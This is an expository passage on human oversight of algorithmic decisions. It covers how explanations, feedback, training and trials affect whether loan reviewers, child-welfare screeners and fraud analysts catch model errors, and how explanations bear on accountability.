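| Contrast with a predicted mistake | 47% | 58% |
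| Contrast with a random alternative | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the person's own first answer | 43% | 59% |

People who saw the predicted mistake learned significantly more than people who saw ordinary explanations. The difference was less than half a question per person on a five-question final test, and nobody checked whether it lasted. It is less certain that predicting the mistake matters, because their advantage over people who saw a random alternative could be due to chance (P = 0.09).

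The last column is more important for oversight. People who had learned more about exercise became better at the task but still followed just as many wrong recommendations as before. When the simulated system was wrong, its explanation compared one unsuitable exercise with another, so a participant who trusted the comparison had no reason to consider other exercises.

A loan reviewer has two choices, and Buçinca and colleagues note that contrastive and counterfactual explanations are hard to tell apart when there are only two options. The lender could still address a common misconception. For example, the screen might show that many reviewers would refuse an applicant because of a gap in employment, but that past applicants with one gap and no missed payments mostly repaid. To do this, the lender would need a record of what its reviewers decide without the model's help.

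It would also have to be sure that the pattern is true. Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty caution that explanations can hinder learning when people encounter misleading regularities, and a model may depend on a spurious correlation. In the earlier example, a broker's customers defaulted because of a fraud that has since ended. A reviewer who sees "broker" at the top of forty refusals will probably conclude that this broker's customers are bad risks. Even if every explanation were faithful to the model, she would have learned something false about borrowers. She may also keep the belief after the lender has corrected the model, and begin to override its approvals.

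### What outcome feedback adds

Feedback about outcomes could expose a false belief like this one, if the reviewer saw that the broker's recent customers had repaid. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) examined how often participants got such feedback in the 74 studies behind the Vaccaro meta-analysis. That meta-analysis found that people working with a system did worse on average than whichever did better alone, the people or the system. Only ten of the studies had conditions in which participants learned the right answer after deciding. The typical study had one session, no practice and about 30 cases.

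The results depended on whether people had feedback as well as explanations. The measure is again Hedges' *g*, and a positive number means that people with the system performed better than both people alone and the system alone.

| Condition | Number of results | *g* | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

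Berger and colleagues argue that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback how reliable the system is. This is plausible, because a participant who sees the right answers can discover that a certain kind of explanation tends to accompany mistakes. Without the answers, she can only judge how convincing each explanation sounds. In studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

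But this is more a reason to run better experiments than to redesign a lender's office. The interval for explanations with feedback includes zero, and its 24 results come from only four of the 74 studies, on tasks such as predicting reoffending, judging reviews and labelling images. None of the 74 directly compared people with and without feedback, so something else about those four could be responsible. Berger and colleagues adjusted for twelve other features one at a time, and the direction of the effect stayed the same, but they accept that their evidence is only correlational.

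The feedback in these experiments was also far better than most deployers can provide, since it nearly always came after every case. Berger and colleagues note that delayed or noisy feedback hinders learning, and the feedback a lender gets is both delayed and noisy.

### What child-welfare workers learned by themselves

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used an algorithm since August 2016 to help its staff decide which reports of possible child neglect or abuse to investigate. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool gives each report a score from 1 to 20, based on hundreds of items in public records. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), the tool estimates the probability of safety problems so serious that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years. A call screener recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor decides. If the score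 is high enough for a mandatory investigation, the supervisor must use an override process to close the report.

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues observed and interviewed 13 of these workers after the tool had been in use for about five years. Most knew very little about how it worked. They remembered some training on how to run it, but few could recall learning which factors it used. The tool displayed only a number or an instruction to screen the case in or out. The county published detailed documents for the public but gave its workers little information because it feared they would manipulate the inputs to get the score they wanted.

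The workers taught themselves by betting on what the next score would be, discussing surprising scores with colleagues, and sometimes running the tool with and without a family member to see what changed. They became fairly good at predicting scores, but some of what they learned was wrong. They thought a report with more people on it would get a higher score. That was true of parents and alleged perpetrators, but each additional child lowered the score. They also thought receiving welfare benefits counted against a family, although the tool had stopped using those records in 2018. One screener told the researchers that the allegations had no effect on the score, then reran a case with new allegations and saw the score rise.

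Even if the workers had understood the score perfectly, they would not have known what to do with it. They wanted to know whether a child was safe now, but the tool predicted what might happen over two years. One screener pointed out that only the agency can remove children, so its own involvement makes the predicted outcome more likely. Workers could send comments about scores they doubted, but some replies only explained why the score was right, and some workers gave up commenting.

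Child welfare workers who screened reports with a scoring tool caught many wrong scores. For part of the tool's early use, a technical glitch gave it wrong inputs, so the displayed score sometimes differed from the one the model should have produced. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. Among reports with displayed scores between 11 and 15, workers sent almost 60% for investigation when the score was too low, and around 30% otherwise. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the children whose score had been too low, and for 15% of the others. Those investigators do not see the score, so they were unlikely to be following it.

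Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the reports that would not have been marked as mandatory with the right inputs, compared with 66% of all the reports that the tool marked as mandatory. Workers needed a supervisor's approval to skip a mandatory investigation, which may have discouraged some from doing so.

De-Arteaga and colleagues identified these errors by comparing the displayed score with the score the model would have given with correct inputs. The model could also be wrong when its inputs were correct, and nobody knows what happened to every child whose report the county did not investigate. The workers had no explanations, but they had the caller's account, direct access to the records with the correct data, and years of experience reading those records without a score. A screener who knew that a father was in jail and had no contact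 with the child could discount his record even if the tool did not.

The tool and the workers may also have corrected each other's biases. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) credits the workers with reducing racial disparities in the tool's recommendations. Rittenhouse (2026) finds that introducing the tool reduced disparities between Black and White children in investigations and removals. These findings are compatible because the first compares the workers' decisions with the tool's recommendations, while the second compares decisions made with and without the tool.

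### Starting from what the worker should be able to do

Developers often choose an explanation method first and then test whether anyone finds it useful. Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI*, propose the reverse order. They borrow it from lesson planning, where teachers who use "backward design" decide what students should be able to do before they decide what to teach. The workers take part throughout:

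1. Set learning objectives. One objective for the Allegheny workers was "the ability to identify cases where a model may be more or less reliable". At the invented lender, it might be to recognise self-employed applicants whom the model wrongly refuses.
2. Decide how to measure success. The designers ask the workers what they would do differently if they had learned this. The lender could count how many wrong refusals its reviewers overturn in a set of old files, and how many right ones.
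3. Design the explanation or exercise. Only now does the lender choose between, say, a chart of attributions, a note on how many months the income figure covers, and an hour of practice.
4. Test it and revise. If reviewers overturn more refusals of every kind, they have only become more lenient, and the lender has to change the exercise or the objective.

The second step can expose a disagreement about what the system is for. Allegheny's existing measures judged decisions by the same outcome the tool was built to predict. Training workers to do well on those measures would have taught them to decide as the tool does, even though many of them thought it was predicting the wrong outcome. Kawakami and colleagues expected that working through the steps would reveal a need for a fundamentally different tool, and did not plan to introduce full training for the existing one.

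They sketched two exercises. In the first, workers guess the score for a case and immediately learn how close they were. This is a more structured version of the bets they were already making, and it would correct mistakes such as the one about the number of children, but it teaches only how the tool behaves. In the second, workers decide real past cases with the tool's prediction and then receive feedback, which could teach them when to rely on the tool. This exercise is more useful but much harder to build, because someone has to determine what the right decision was. A child's later removal from home isn't a neutral measure of that if the county's own investigation made removal more likely.

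*Training Towards Critical Use* (Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues, 2023) defines "critical use" as the ability to weigh a prediction against knowledge that the person has and the model lacks. In a randomised online experiment, the researchers gave novices accelerated practice on child-welfare screening decisions. The novices' disagreements with the system came to resemble those of experienced workers, and the novices drew on written accounts of the cases, which the model had not seen. This is encouraging, although its value depends on how good the experienced workers' own decisions are.

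None of these exercises requires an account of the model's inner workings, and Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty argue that such an account may sometimes be unnecessary. To help people learn, it could be enough to tell them the model's limitations or how informative its data are, or to let them test its output against other sources. For example, MIT News describes training for people who look for traffic lights in photographs with an AI's help, which doesn't require them to know how the AI detects the lights. An algorithm finds a group of cases and turns it into a rule, such as to ignore the AI on a highway at night. The trainee then practises on a blurry image of a highway at night. If she gets it wrong, she sees the right answer and how well people and the AI do on such images, and she repeats the exercise at the end.

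The Allegheny workers' success with wrong scores supports this argument, but only partly. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the workers might have discovered the glitch itself if the tool had displayed the inputs behind each score, but that they might also have trusted the display and stopped looking at the original records. Several workers wanted to know the main factors behind a score, and one said she would pay more attention to the score if she knew them. This is another reason for the lender to link the model's inputs to the documents they came from.

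### Losing a skill

People can also get worse at a task while a system helps them with it. The evidence from real workplaces is thin. Buçinca and colleagues cite a case described by Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, in which a firm stopped using software for managing fixed assets after many years, and its accountants' skills turned out to have declined. The decline had presumably gone unnoticed because the software was doing the work. One case can't show how common this is, or whether explanations would have prevented it.

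The loss could take a different form in Allegheny, where new workers may never learn the skill. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the workers in their data had learned to decide without a score, and ask whether people hired later would catch as many errors. By the time of the interviews, four of the nine call screeners had never done the job without the tool. Nobody has repeated the analysis of wrong scores with workers like them.

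Any loss of skill must be weighed against the benefits of using the system, which can be large. In the field experiment in *Better Together?* (2025), hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21% when child-protection workers had an algorithm's support. The evaluation lasted several years, but the paper calls for longer ones and expresses hope that workers will learn from the algorithm and make better decisions over time.

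*Tool and Trainer?* (2025), a paper on cancer diagnosis, distinguishes the help a system gives during training from the help it gives with real cases. It argues that a learner who first gains a sound understanding of the task can better judge each prediction later, and hypothesizes that people will do better with both kinds of help than with training alone.

The lender could also keep its reviewers in practice by withholding the model's recommendation on 50 cases a week. If reviewers alone were right 75% of the time and the model 85%, the lender would make about five fewer right decisions a week. It could avoid most of that loss by showing reviewers the recommendation after they had decided and letting them change their minds. This would also give it the record of unaided decisions it needs to measure appropriate reliance and identify common misconceptions.

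### Outcomes the lender never sees

Practice without feedback may preserve a skill, but it can also preserve a mistake. What the lender eventually finds out about a case depends on what its reviewer decided:

| Recommendation | Reviewer's decision | What the lender learns |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Approve | Whether the applicant repays |
| Approve | Refuse | Nothing |
| Refuse | Approve | Whether the applicant repays |
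| Refuse | Refuse | Nothing |

Suppose the weekly 1,000 recommendations consist of 700 approvals and 300 refusals, and that 70 of the approved applicants will default while 80 of the refused applicants would have repaid. If the reviewers confirm every recommendation, they will learn about the 70 defaults after a year or two but never learn that the other 80 would have repaid. They would conclude from this feedback that the model's only fault is being too lenient.

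The reviewers might then become stricter, and their records would seem to show that they were right. If they overrode 100 of the 700 approvals at random, they would prevent about ten defaults and refuse about 90 people who would have repaid. The lender would see about ten fewer defaults but would never find out that the other 90 would have repaid. The reviewers would have learned another false regularity from accurate feedback.

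The hotline workers have a similar problem. If they decide not to investigate, they may learn that a child was in danger only if someone calls again.

One way to give reviewers feedback is to mix test cases with known answers into their work. The lender could use old loans whose outcomes it knows, or copy a real file and plant an error in it, such as an income that doesn't match the payslip. After deciding a test case, the reviewer would immediately find out whether she was right. Twenty such cases a week would take one of the reviewers' 50 hours.

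The share of wrong recommendations among the test cases affects both how long the test takes and what reviewers learn from it. If the share is the usual 15%, reviewers see only three wrong recommendations a week, and the lender needs about three months to collect 40. Even with that many, reviewers who catch 40% of errors could easily score anywhere from 25% to 55%. If half the recommendations are wrong, the lender collects 40 much sooner, but reviewers may learn that the model is wrong half the time and override it far too often. It would be safer to use such a set in separate practice sessions and tell reviewers how it differs from their normal work. Old loans also include only people whom the lender approved.

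A panel of experienced loan officers could cover refusals as well. Its members would judge a sample of files separately, with plenty of time and without seeing the model's recommendation. If three experts each spent half an hour on thirty files a month, the work would take 45 hours, nearly a full week of the reviewers' time. Reviewers would hear the result within days and could ask the panel for its reasons, which isn't possible when the only feedback is a default. But a panel gives an opinion about whether an applicant would have repaid, and its members may share the reviewers' prejudices or misjudge the same freelancers. The lender could test the panel on old loans with known outcomes. If its members predict those outcomes no better than the model does, reviewers shouldn't treat their view as the right answer.

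In a delayed audit, the lender would wait a year or two after a decision, then compare the actual outcome with the file, recommendation and explanation that the reviewer saw, provided it had kept them. Few reviewers will remember individual cases by then, so they would learn more from patterns, such as finding that most of the self-employed applicants they approved against the model's advice repaid. Credit agencies' records could show that some refused applicants borrowed elsewhere and repaid. Those loans may have been smaller and on different terms, however, so they are only a rough guide to whether the applicants would have repaid the original lender.

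The lender could close more of the gap by approving a small random sample of applicants it would otherwise refuse. In the example, about 73% of the refused applicants would default, so the lender would probably limit the sample to those just below the threshold. It would still knowingly lend to some people who can't repay, which harms them as well as the lender, and consumer-credit law may restrict such lending.

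Another weakness of all the slow methods is that the lender may have retrained its model by the time the outcomes arrive. Its reviewers would then be learning when to trust a system they no longer use. What they learn about borrowers would stay useful longer, unless the economy had also changed.

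## Testing explanations with the people who will use them

The hypothetical lender has several promising ways to help its reviewers, such as linking each input to its source document or giving them an hour of practice on old files. The evidence for these methods comes mostly from online study participants who had never done the task before. The lender has to run its own tests to learn whether any of them would help two loan reviewers who have three minutes per case. It can start with interviews and a paper sketch and work up to a trial on real files.

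### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts tests of explanations by who takes part and what they do. A functionally grounded test has no participants. The developer computes a property that stands in for quality, such as how few factors an explanation lists. In a human-grounded test, people do a simplified task. They might pick the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation (forward simulation), or say what would have to change for the output to change. In an application-grounded test, the system's users do their real task, or part of it, and the researchers measure how well they do it.

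The lender could run a functionally grounded test by checking whether SHAP ranks the same factor first each time it runs. It could run a human-grounded test by paying 200 people online to predict the model's refusals, or an application-grounded test by giving its own reviewers real files. Doshi-Velez and Kim see a use for all three. Functionally grounded tests suit methods that are still immature, or that resemble methods people have already found useful. Human-grounded tests suit general questions, such as which explanations people can grasp under severe time pressure. For application-grounded tests, Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the program's explanation with one that a person wrote. If a note from an experienced loan officer doesn't help the reviewers, a computed chart probably won't either.

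Many explanation methods are never tested with people, though it is hard to say how many. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a research database. Only 253 had words in the title or abstract that suggested a test with people, and 128 of those (0.7% of all the papers) had run one.

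The true share is almost certainly higher, because Suh and colleagues read only the 253 papers and counted all the others as untested. Their search covered phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human experiment" but not "user study", a common name for such a test. They reply that even a tenfold error would leave only 7%. An earlier review that they cite, by Nauta and colleagues, is probably a better guide. It examined 300 papers from leading conferences and found that one in five included a test with users. Suh and colleagues' findings are more reliable for the papers they did read. Of the 237 relevant ones, 46% included no test with people, although their abstracts used terms for human testing.

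The tests that do exist are often weak. Suh and colleagues found some that asked participants little more than whether they thought the method was explainable. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) reviewed 121 studies with users, of which 81 had fewer than 100 participants and only 35 reported using experts in the subject. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found 21 purely quantitative studies with 16 or fewer participants. It recommends that researchers who can find only a few clinicians interview them thoroughly, which is more informative than averaging results from so few people.

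### Finding out what overseers need

Interviews are also the natural first step for a deployer that has some idea of what its reviewers should learn to do. A reviewer may not know what kind of explanation she wants, but she can describe the last recommendation she doubted and what she looked up to check it.

Research on expertise can suggest what to listen for. In *The need for the human-centred explanation for ML-based clinical decision support systems*, Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2023) point out that experts use surprisingly few cues to make decisions. In studies they cite, radiologists used two to six and pathologists used one to four. Experts also group details into familiar patterns, and irrelevant information can make their decisions worse. From these findings and research on communication, Jia and colleagues conclude that an explanation for clinicians should meet four requirements.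 It should give the most relevant information when they need it, come in different types, work at different levels of abstraction (a small "crater" in an X-ray as well as the pixels that form it), and let clinicians ask questions.

These requirements are reasonable, but they come from theory, and a test can contradict them. In the loan experiment by He and colleagues, the GPT-4 chatbot that let people ask anything also led them to abandon correct decisions more often than any other interface did.

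In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) let people try overseeing an AI system before asking what they needed. Twelve students and researchers with grading experience took part in four workshops. They had 20 minutes to check the system's marks on 82 exam answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Most began grading every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the system's, but found this inefficient and frustrating. On reflection, they thought it would be better to focus on certain answers, such as those with full marks or none, or those where a few missing points would make a student fail.

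In the discussions that followed, participants asked for a clear idea of their role, insight into what the system was good at and how it reached its marks, a way to contribute something meaningful, and contact with other overseers or with the system itself. One participant reported falling back into old grading habits because of the layout of the answers. Two groups then designed screens without a button to accept or reject each mark, so that users would be less tempted to regrade everything.

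An interview about explanations might have missed this problem, because it came from a screen that looked like a pile of exams. But the workshops can't show that the new designs work, because the designs existed only on paper and nobody measured whether they helped people catch more errors. Some requests may even be harmful. One group gave the system a human-like name and appearance, which Faas and colleagues warn could increase bias. A UK lender that copied the screens without an accept button might also fail the test for meaningful human involvement.

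### Testing whether people understand

The lender can use a prototype to check whether people understand an explanation. *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* did this for an algorithm that Austria's employment agency piloted in 2018 but never put into regular use. It used attributes such as age, gender and education to estimate job seekers' chances of finding work, and it counted caring duties only for women.

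Thirty people saw the same flow chart of the algorithm. Ten read comments on it, ten had a researcher talk them through it, and ten clicked through an interactive version. All thirty then estimated some job seekers' chances, described how the algorithm would treat a new case, and explained why it ranked a man without caring duties above a similar woman who had them. The researchers looked for six signs of understanding, taken from education research: being able to explain something, interpret it, apply it, see it in perspective, empathise with others' views of it and reflect on one's own.

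Nobody showed all six, though several people combined up to four in one answer. The written version caused the most difficulty, and people in the conversation group showed more interpretation, empathy and self-reflection. This method reveals things a rating scale would miss. A car mechanic who had read the text said he had halfway understood it, but he could not say what happened to the data. He judged one of the algorithm's classifications fair because he had thought the same.

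The comparison between formats is weaker. People in the conversation group talked more, which gave them more chances to show understanding. Nobody could look at the explanation again during the tasks, so the results partly reflect memory. Only five participants worked in employment services. The study examined whether people could discuss the algorithm and its fairness, but did not test whether they would notice a wrong classification.

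### Simple tasks and ratings can mislead

A simple task or questionnaire that could predict how well people will decide would save a lot of money. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, using two kinds of explanation for a simulated system that judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of a meal. One showed four similar meals, and the other listed the ingredients the system had recognised. In the simple task, 183 people predicted what the system would decide. In the realistic task, another 65 people saw the system's recommendations, which were right 75% of the time, and made the decision themselves.

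| Result | Similar meals | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Simple task: predicted the system's output correctly | 64% | 64% |
| Simple task: preferred this explanation | 62% | 38% |
| Realistic task: preferred this explanation | 37% | 63% |
| Realistic task: decided correctly when the system was right | 78% | 81% |
| Realistic task: decided correctly when the system was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The prediction scores did not show that one explanation would help people catch more errors. In the realistic task, people tended to prefer the worse one. A designer who relied on preferences in the simple task would have picked the better one, but only by luck. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results. They suspect that people read an explanation carefully when they have to predict the system's output from it, but often skip it when they only have to decide about the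 meal.

Thinking aloud may have a similar effect. Participants say what they are thinking as they work, so an observer can notice when they misread a chart. When 11 people did the realistic task this way, eight preferred the similar meals, as people had in the simple task. The group was very small, but the lender should still be careful about using such sessions to judge how closely its reviewers will read an explanation in their daily work.

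Small tests are better for finding misreadings. Suppose three people in ten would take a SHAP value of zero for debt to mean that debt didn't matter. With five participants, the chance of seeing this misreading at least once is 83% (1 − 0.7⁵). With only the lender's two reviewers, it is 51%.

Each of the common measures has its own weakness:

| Measure | How the lender would take it | How it can mislead |
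|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Ask reviewers how useful they find the explanation | They may like it because it makes agreeing easier |
| Trust | Ask whether they would rely on the model | The answer doesn't reveal which recommendations they follow |
| Understanding | Ask them to explain the model in their own words | They may understand the model and share its mistakes |
| Predicting the output | Ask what the model will recommend for a file | The question forces them to read an explanation they might otherwise skip |
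| Decision accuracy | Compare final decisions with the right answers | It can rise just because they agree more often with a good model |
| Reliance | Count wrong recommendations followed and right ones rejected | Either count alone can reward someone who always agrees or always refuses to |
| Time | Record the minutes spent on each case | A fast reviewer may be efficient or careless |

Even experiments designed to measure reliance often report measures that can't show whether that reliance was appropriate. Of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis, sixteen reported accuracy, eight reported how often people agreed with the system, and eight reported how often they switched to its answer. The agreement and switching measures don't account for whether the system's advice was good. The review also notes that people can express high trust in a system simply because it agrees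 with them.

Ratings remain common in new research. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), 166 people online used a questionnaire to rate two explanations of why a product review might be fake, one with highlighted words and one with a short text by a language model. Such ratings can show which explanation people like better, but not which one helps them spot fake reviews. A deployer may still need to know which one people prefer, since they could ignore an explanation they hate.

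### A test with fraud analysts

The closest example for a lender's trial comes from an online retailer. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which three professional fraud analysts reviewed past transactions for which the retailer's model gave uncertain predictions. About 15% of the transactions were fraudulent. As in their normal work, the analysts could approve a transaction, decline it or pass it to a senior colleague.

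The analysts judged 500 transactions under each of seven conditions. The researchers measured success by the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions would lose, counting a missed fraud nearly four times as heavily as a blocked sale of the same value. The times below include ten extra minutes for every transaction an analyst passed on.

| What the analysts saw | Average seconds | Right decisions | Revenue lost | Sure of their decision |
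|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data only | 79 | 76.6% | 9.5% | 12% |
| Data and risk score | 51 | 82.2% | 8.9% | 24% |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 67 | 81.9% | 9.7% | 27% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 66 | 80.9% | 10.0% | 33% |
| Score and LIME | 58 | 83.2% | 11.6% | 36% |
| Score and random factors | 56 | 82.7% | 9.0% | – |
| Score and irrelevant factors | 62 | 81.2% | 9.7% | – |

The score made the analysts faster and more accurate. The three real explanations, all feature attributions, made them more confident but didn't significantly improve their decisions, and two of the three significantly slowed them down. The last two rows show placebos, one of which listed details such as the seconds in the transaction's timestamp. The analysts recognised that the placebos gave poor information, but did about as well with them as with the real explanations.

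Accuracy, given in the column of right decisions, can be misleading. An analyst who approved everything would have been right about 85% of the time, more often than in any row of the table, but would have stopped no fraud.

An earlier experiment with the same analysts, *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), was more favourable to explanations. According to Amarasinghe and colleagues, the score alone had made the analysts less accurate, and explanations recovered much of the loss. But half of the transactions in that experiment were fraudulent, and the researchers measured plain accuracy. Amarasinghe and colleagues changed several things at once, so it isn't clear which of them explain the different result.

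The later test has limits too. All three analysts went through the conditions in almost the same order, starting with the data alone, so they had more practice by the time they saw explanations. They caught 49% of frauds with the score alone and between 38% and 41% with the real explanations. But each condition contained only about 75 frauds, so the margin of error on the difference between two conditions is around 16 percentage points. The test therefore can't rule out that explanations did real harm or helped a little.

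### A trial for the lender

The lender should compare at least three conditions: the file alone, the file with the recommendation, and the file with the recommendation and the explanation. Without the second, it could not tell whether an improvement came from the explanation or from the recommendation. Amarasinghe and colleagues criticise a well-known test of SHAP with five anaesthetists for this reason. As a further comparison, the lender can calculate how many decisions would be right if it always followed the model, which requires no reviewers.

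The test also needs enough wrong recommendations. At an error rate of 15%, 40 test files contain only six. A reviewer who catches 40% of errors in the long run has an 18% chance of catching four or more of those six, and a reviewer who catches 60% has the same chance of catching two or fewer, so the weaker reviewer could easily look better. Johnson had 12 wrong recommendations in 40 cases, but only because that system was wrong twice as often as the lender's.

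If the lender wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 60% in the share of errors caught, it needs about 97 wrong recommendations in each condition by the usual formula. At its normal error rate, that means roughly 650 files per condition, or 1,950 decisions across three conditions. At three minutes each, these would take 97.5 hours, or nearly two weeks of both reviewers' time.

The lender could cut this to 30 hours by making half the recommendations wrong and using 200 files per condition. But it would then measure how reviewers behave with a much worse model.

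The files should be old applications with known outcomes that the lender did not use to train the model, because the model would look better than it is if tested on its training data. Wrong refusals are the hardest to find, but the lender can run its present model on loans it approved before it had the model. If the model recommends refusing a borrower who repaid, that is a wrong refusal. These borrowers may differ from the people who apply today.

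Both reviewers can judge each file, but in different conditions, so that a run of easy files doesn't favour one condition. The lender should also vary the order of the conditions, which the fraud test did not do. The three minutes must include time spent reading the explanation. The reviewers should work whole shifts during the test, because they may stop reading explanations by late afternoon, even if the explanations helped that morning.

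The results of a test with only two reviewers would mostly reflect those two people. A large bank or a regulator could recruit far more professionals, as Gaudeul and colleagues did.

Finally, the lender should write down what counts as success before the test starts. If an explanation has no effect and the lender checks seven independent measures at the usual 5% level, the lender has a 30% chance of finding at least one apparent effect. It could then honestly report that reviewers were more satisfied, or faster, and keep a useless explanation.

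A sensible criterion would be that reviewers catch more errors with the explanation than with the recommendation alone, without losing the gain by overturning right recommendations. Catching 60% of errors instead of 40% adds 30 right decisions per 1,000. Each one-point rise in the percentage of right recommendations that reviewers overturn removes 8.5, so a rise of about 3.5 points would cancel the gain. The trial's margin of error on that rate is also about 3.5 points, so the lender could end up with good evidence that its reviewers catch more errors and still not know whether they make more right decisions. Settling that would take well over 2,000 files per condition. The lender therefore has to decide in advance what it will do if the answer is unclear, and how much worse a wrong refusal is than a wrong approval.

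### Monitoring after launch

Reviewers may behave differently after the trial, when nobody is watching. The ICO's *Human review*, part of the UK regulator's guidance for organisations, recommends testing the review process on a sample of decisions and logging what reviewers do, including their overrides and the reasons for them. It also suggests "mystery shopping", in which the organisation gives reviewers misleading information to check that their input is meaningful.

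The log alone is hard to interpret. If the lender's override rate falls from 8% to 3%, the model may have improved, or the reviewers may have stopped reading. Planted errors can help distinguish the two, because reviewers who still read the files will keep catching them. The lender should also repeat at least part of the trial when it retrains the model or changes the screen, since either could affect which errors reviewers see and how they notice them.

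Walter (2023), in a policy brief written when the AI Act was still a proposal, concludes that nobody should rely on human oversight if tests find that it fails to prevent harm or makes the harm worse. Once the Act's requirements apply, however, an EU lender can't respond to a failed test by dropping its reviewers. It would have to change the explanation, the time reviewers have or the cases they see, and test again.

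### Why deployers seldom run such trials

Johnson calls tests with real experts on real tasks a gold standard that researchers often can't reach or afford. A deployer already employs the experts, but it has other obstacles. The lender would lose two weeks of its reviewers' work and may not have files with known answers. If it bought the system, it may not be able to turn off the explanation for comparison. The AI Act doesn't explicitly require a controlled trial. A deployer may also fear the result, because a regulator or a refused applicant could use a written record that reviewers caught almost none of the system's errors against it.

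Quicker tests can still rule out bad explanations. The lender can check whether the top reasons change every time the program runs without involving any participants. Asking a few people to think aloud as they read a chart can reveal that it is easy to misread. These tests can't show that the remaining explanations help, but they can save the lender from spending two weeks testing one that would have failed.

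The lender could also give a reviewer 40 files, 20 of them with planted errors, which would take her two hours to review. If she catches none of the 20, the lender can be 95% confident that she would catch fewer than 14% of errors of that kind. This would be a damning result, since so many errors should have made her more suspicious than usual. If she catches eight, the true share she would catch could be anywhere from 19% to 64%, which is too wide a range to justify keeping or removing the explanation. The test also covers only errors that the lender knows how to plant, and the lender can't easily fake a freelancer whom the model has misjudged.

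## How explanations bear on responsibility for outcomes

Suppose the lender tests its reviewers and finds that they miss most of the model's errors. Until it fixes this, it will keep refusing loans to people who should have had them, and someone has to be held responsible for those refusals. That could be the reviewer who clicked "confirm", the manager who gave her three minutes to decide, the lender itself or the company that built the model. An explanation can help establish who did what, but it can also make the reviewer look more at fault than she is, because the model's reasons were on her screen.

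### Accountability, liability and blame

Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, complains that people use "accountability" for almost anything good about an organisation, and proposes a narrower definition. An actor is accountable to a forum when it must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about public bodies in the EU, but the definition also fits a private lender answering to a court or a data protection authority.

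By Bovens's definition, a lender doesn't become accountable by publishing a description of its model, since no particular forum has to examine it. A refusal letter with reasons comes closer because the applicant can question them, though she usually needs a regulator or a court to impose consequences. The definition also counts informal consequences, such as bad publicity, and requires only that consequences be possible. The explanation that a reviewer reads before deciding may later become evidence, but it isn't an act of accountability, because the lender isn't yet justifying anything to anyone.

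Liability is a legal duty to remedy a harm, usually by paying for it. Moral responsibility concerns whether someone deserves blame. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) hold that a person is morally responsible for something if she has the power to affect it, knows enough about her situation, and can choose what to do and follow through. They warn against using these conditions as a legal definition.

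The same mistake can lead to different conclusions about accountability, liability and blame. Suppose a reviewer confirms a loan refusal that was based on another person's missed payment. The lender may have to account for the mistake to a regulator. Whether it owes the applicant money depends on her loss and the law she relies on. The reviewer may deserve no blame if the record that would have exposed the mix-up was not on the reviewer's screen.

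A forum also has to work out whose conduct to examine when many people contributed to a decision, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. The forum can hold the whole organisation to account, or the person at the top, or every member, or each individual in proportion to what she did. Holding the organisation to account is quickest, because the forum doesn't need to know who did what. Judging individuals by their contributions is fairest but takes far more information. For the refused applicant, holding the lender to account as an organisation is probably enough. A lender that wants to discipline a reviewer should have to establish what that reviewer contributed to the decision.

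### What an explanation contributes

*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017), written by lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, examines whether AI systems could provide the explanations that the law already demands of people. It concludes that this should generally be technically feasible, though sometimes onerous in practice, and that some parts of an explanation are easy for people and hard for machines, or the reverse. For example, anyone with access to a lender's model can rerun a loan application with a different postcode, but a loan officer can't forget an application and judge it afresh. The loan officer can, however, explain why the lender cares about debt, which is harder for the model.

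Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommended that, for now, AI be held to a standard of explanation similar to the one for humans. This is less demanding than it may sound, because the law rarely requires officials to reveal what they were thinking. They also didn't expect explanation to be enough on its own. In the Berkman Klein Center's announcement of the paper, Doshi-Velez called it "one tool" for holding AI systems accountable. A regulator could also ask the lender for error rates, test the model for discrimination or inspect the office.

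Selbst and Barocas argue in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018) that even a perfect description of a model leaves out why its developers built it that way. Suppose the lender's model rates applicants as riskier if they fill in the form in capital letters. Anyone can understand this rule, but understanding it doesn't help them judge whether it is a good one. To defend the rule, the lender would have to explain why it collected that information, whether it tried a model without it, and who decided that the gain in accuracy justified using it. Selbst and Barocas therefore want developers to document the choices they made while building the model.

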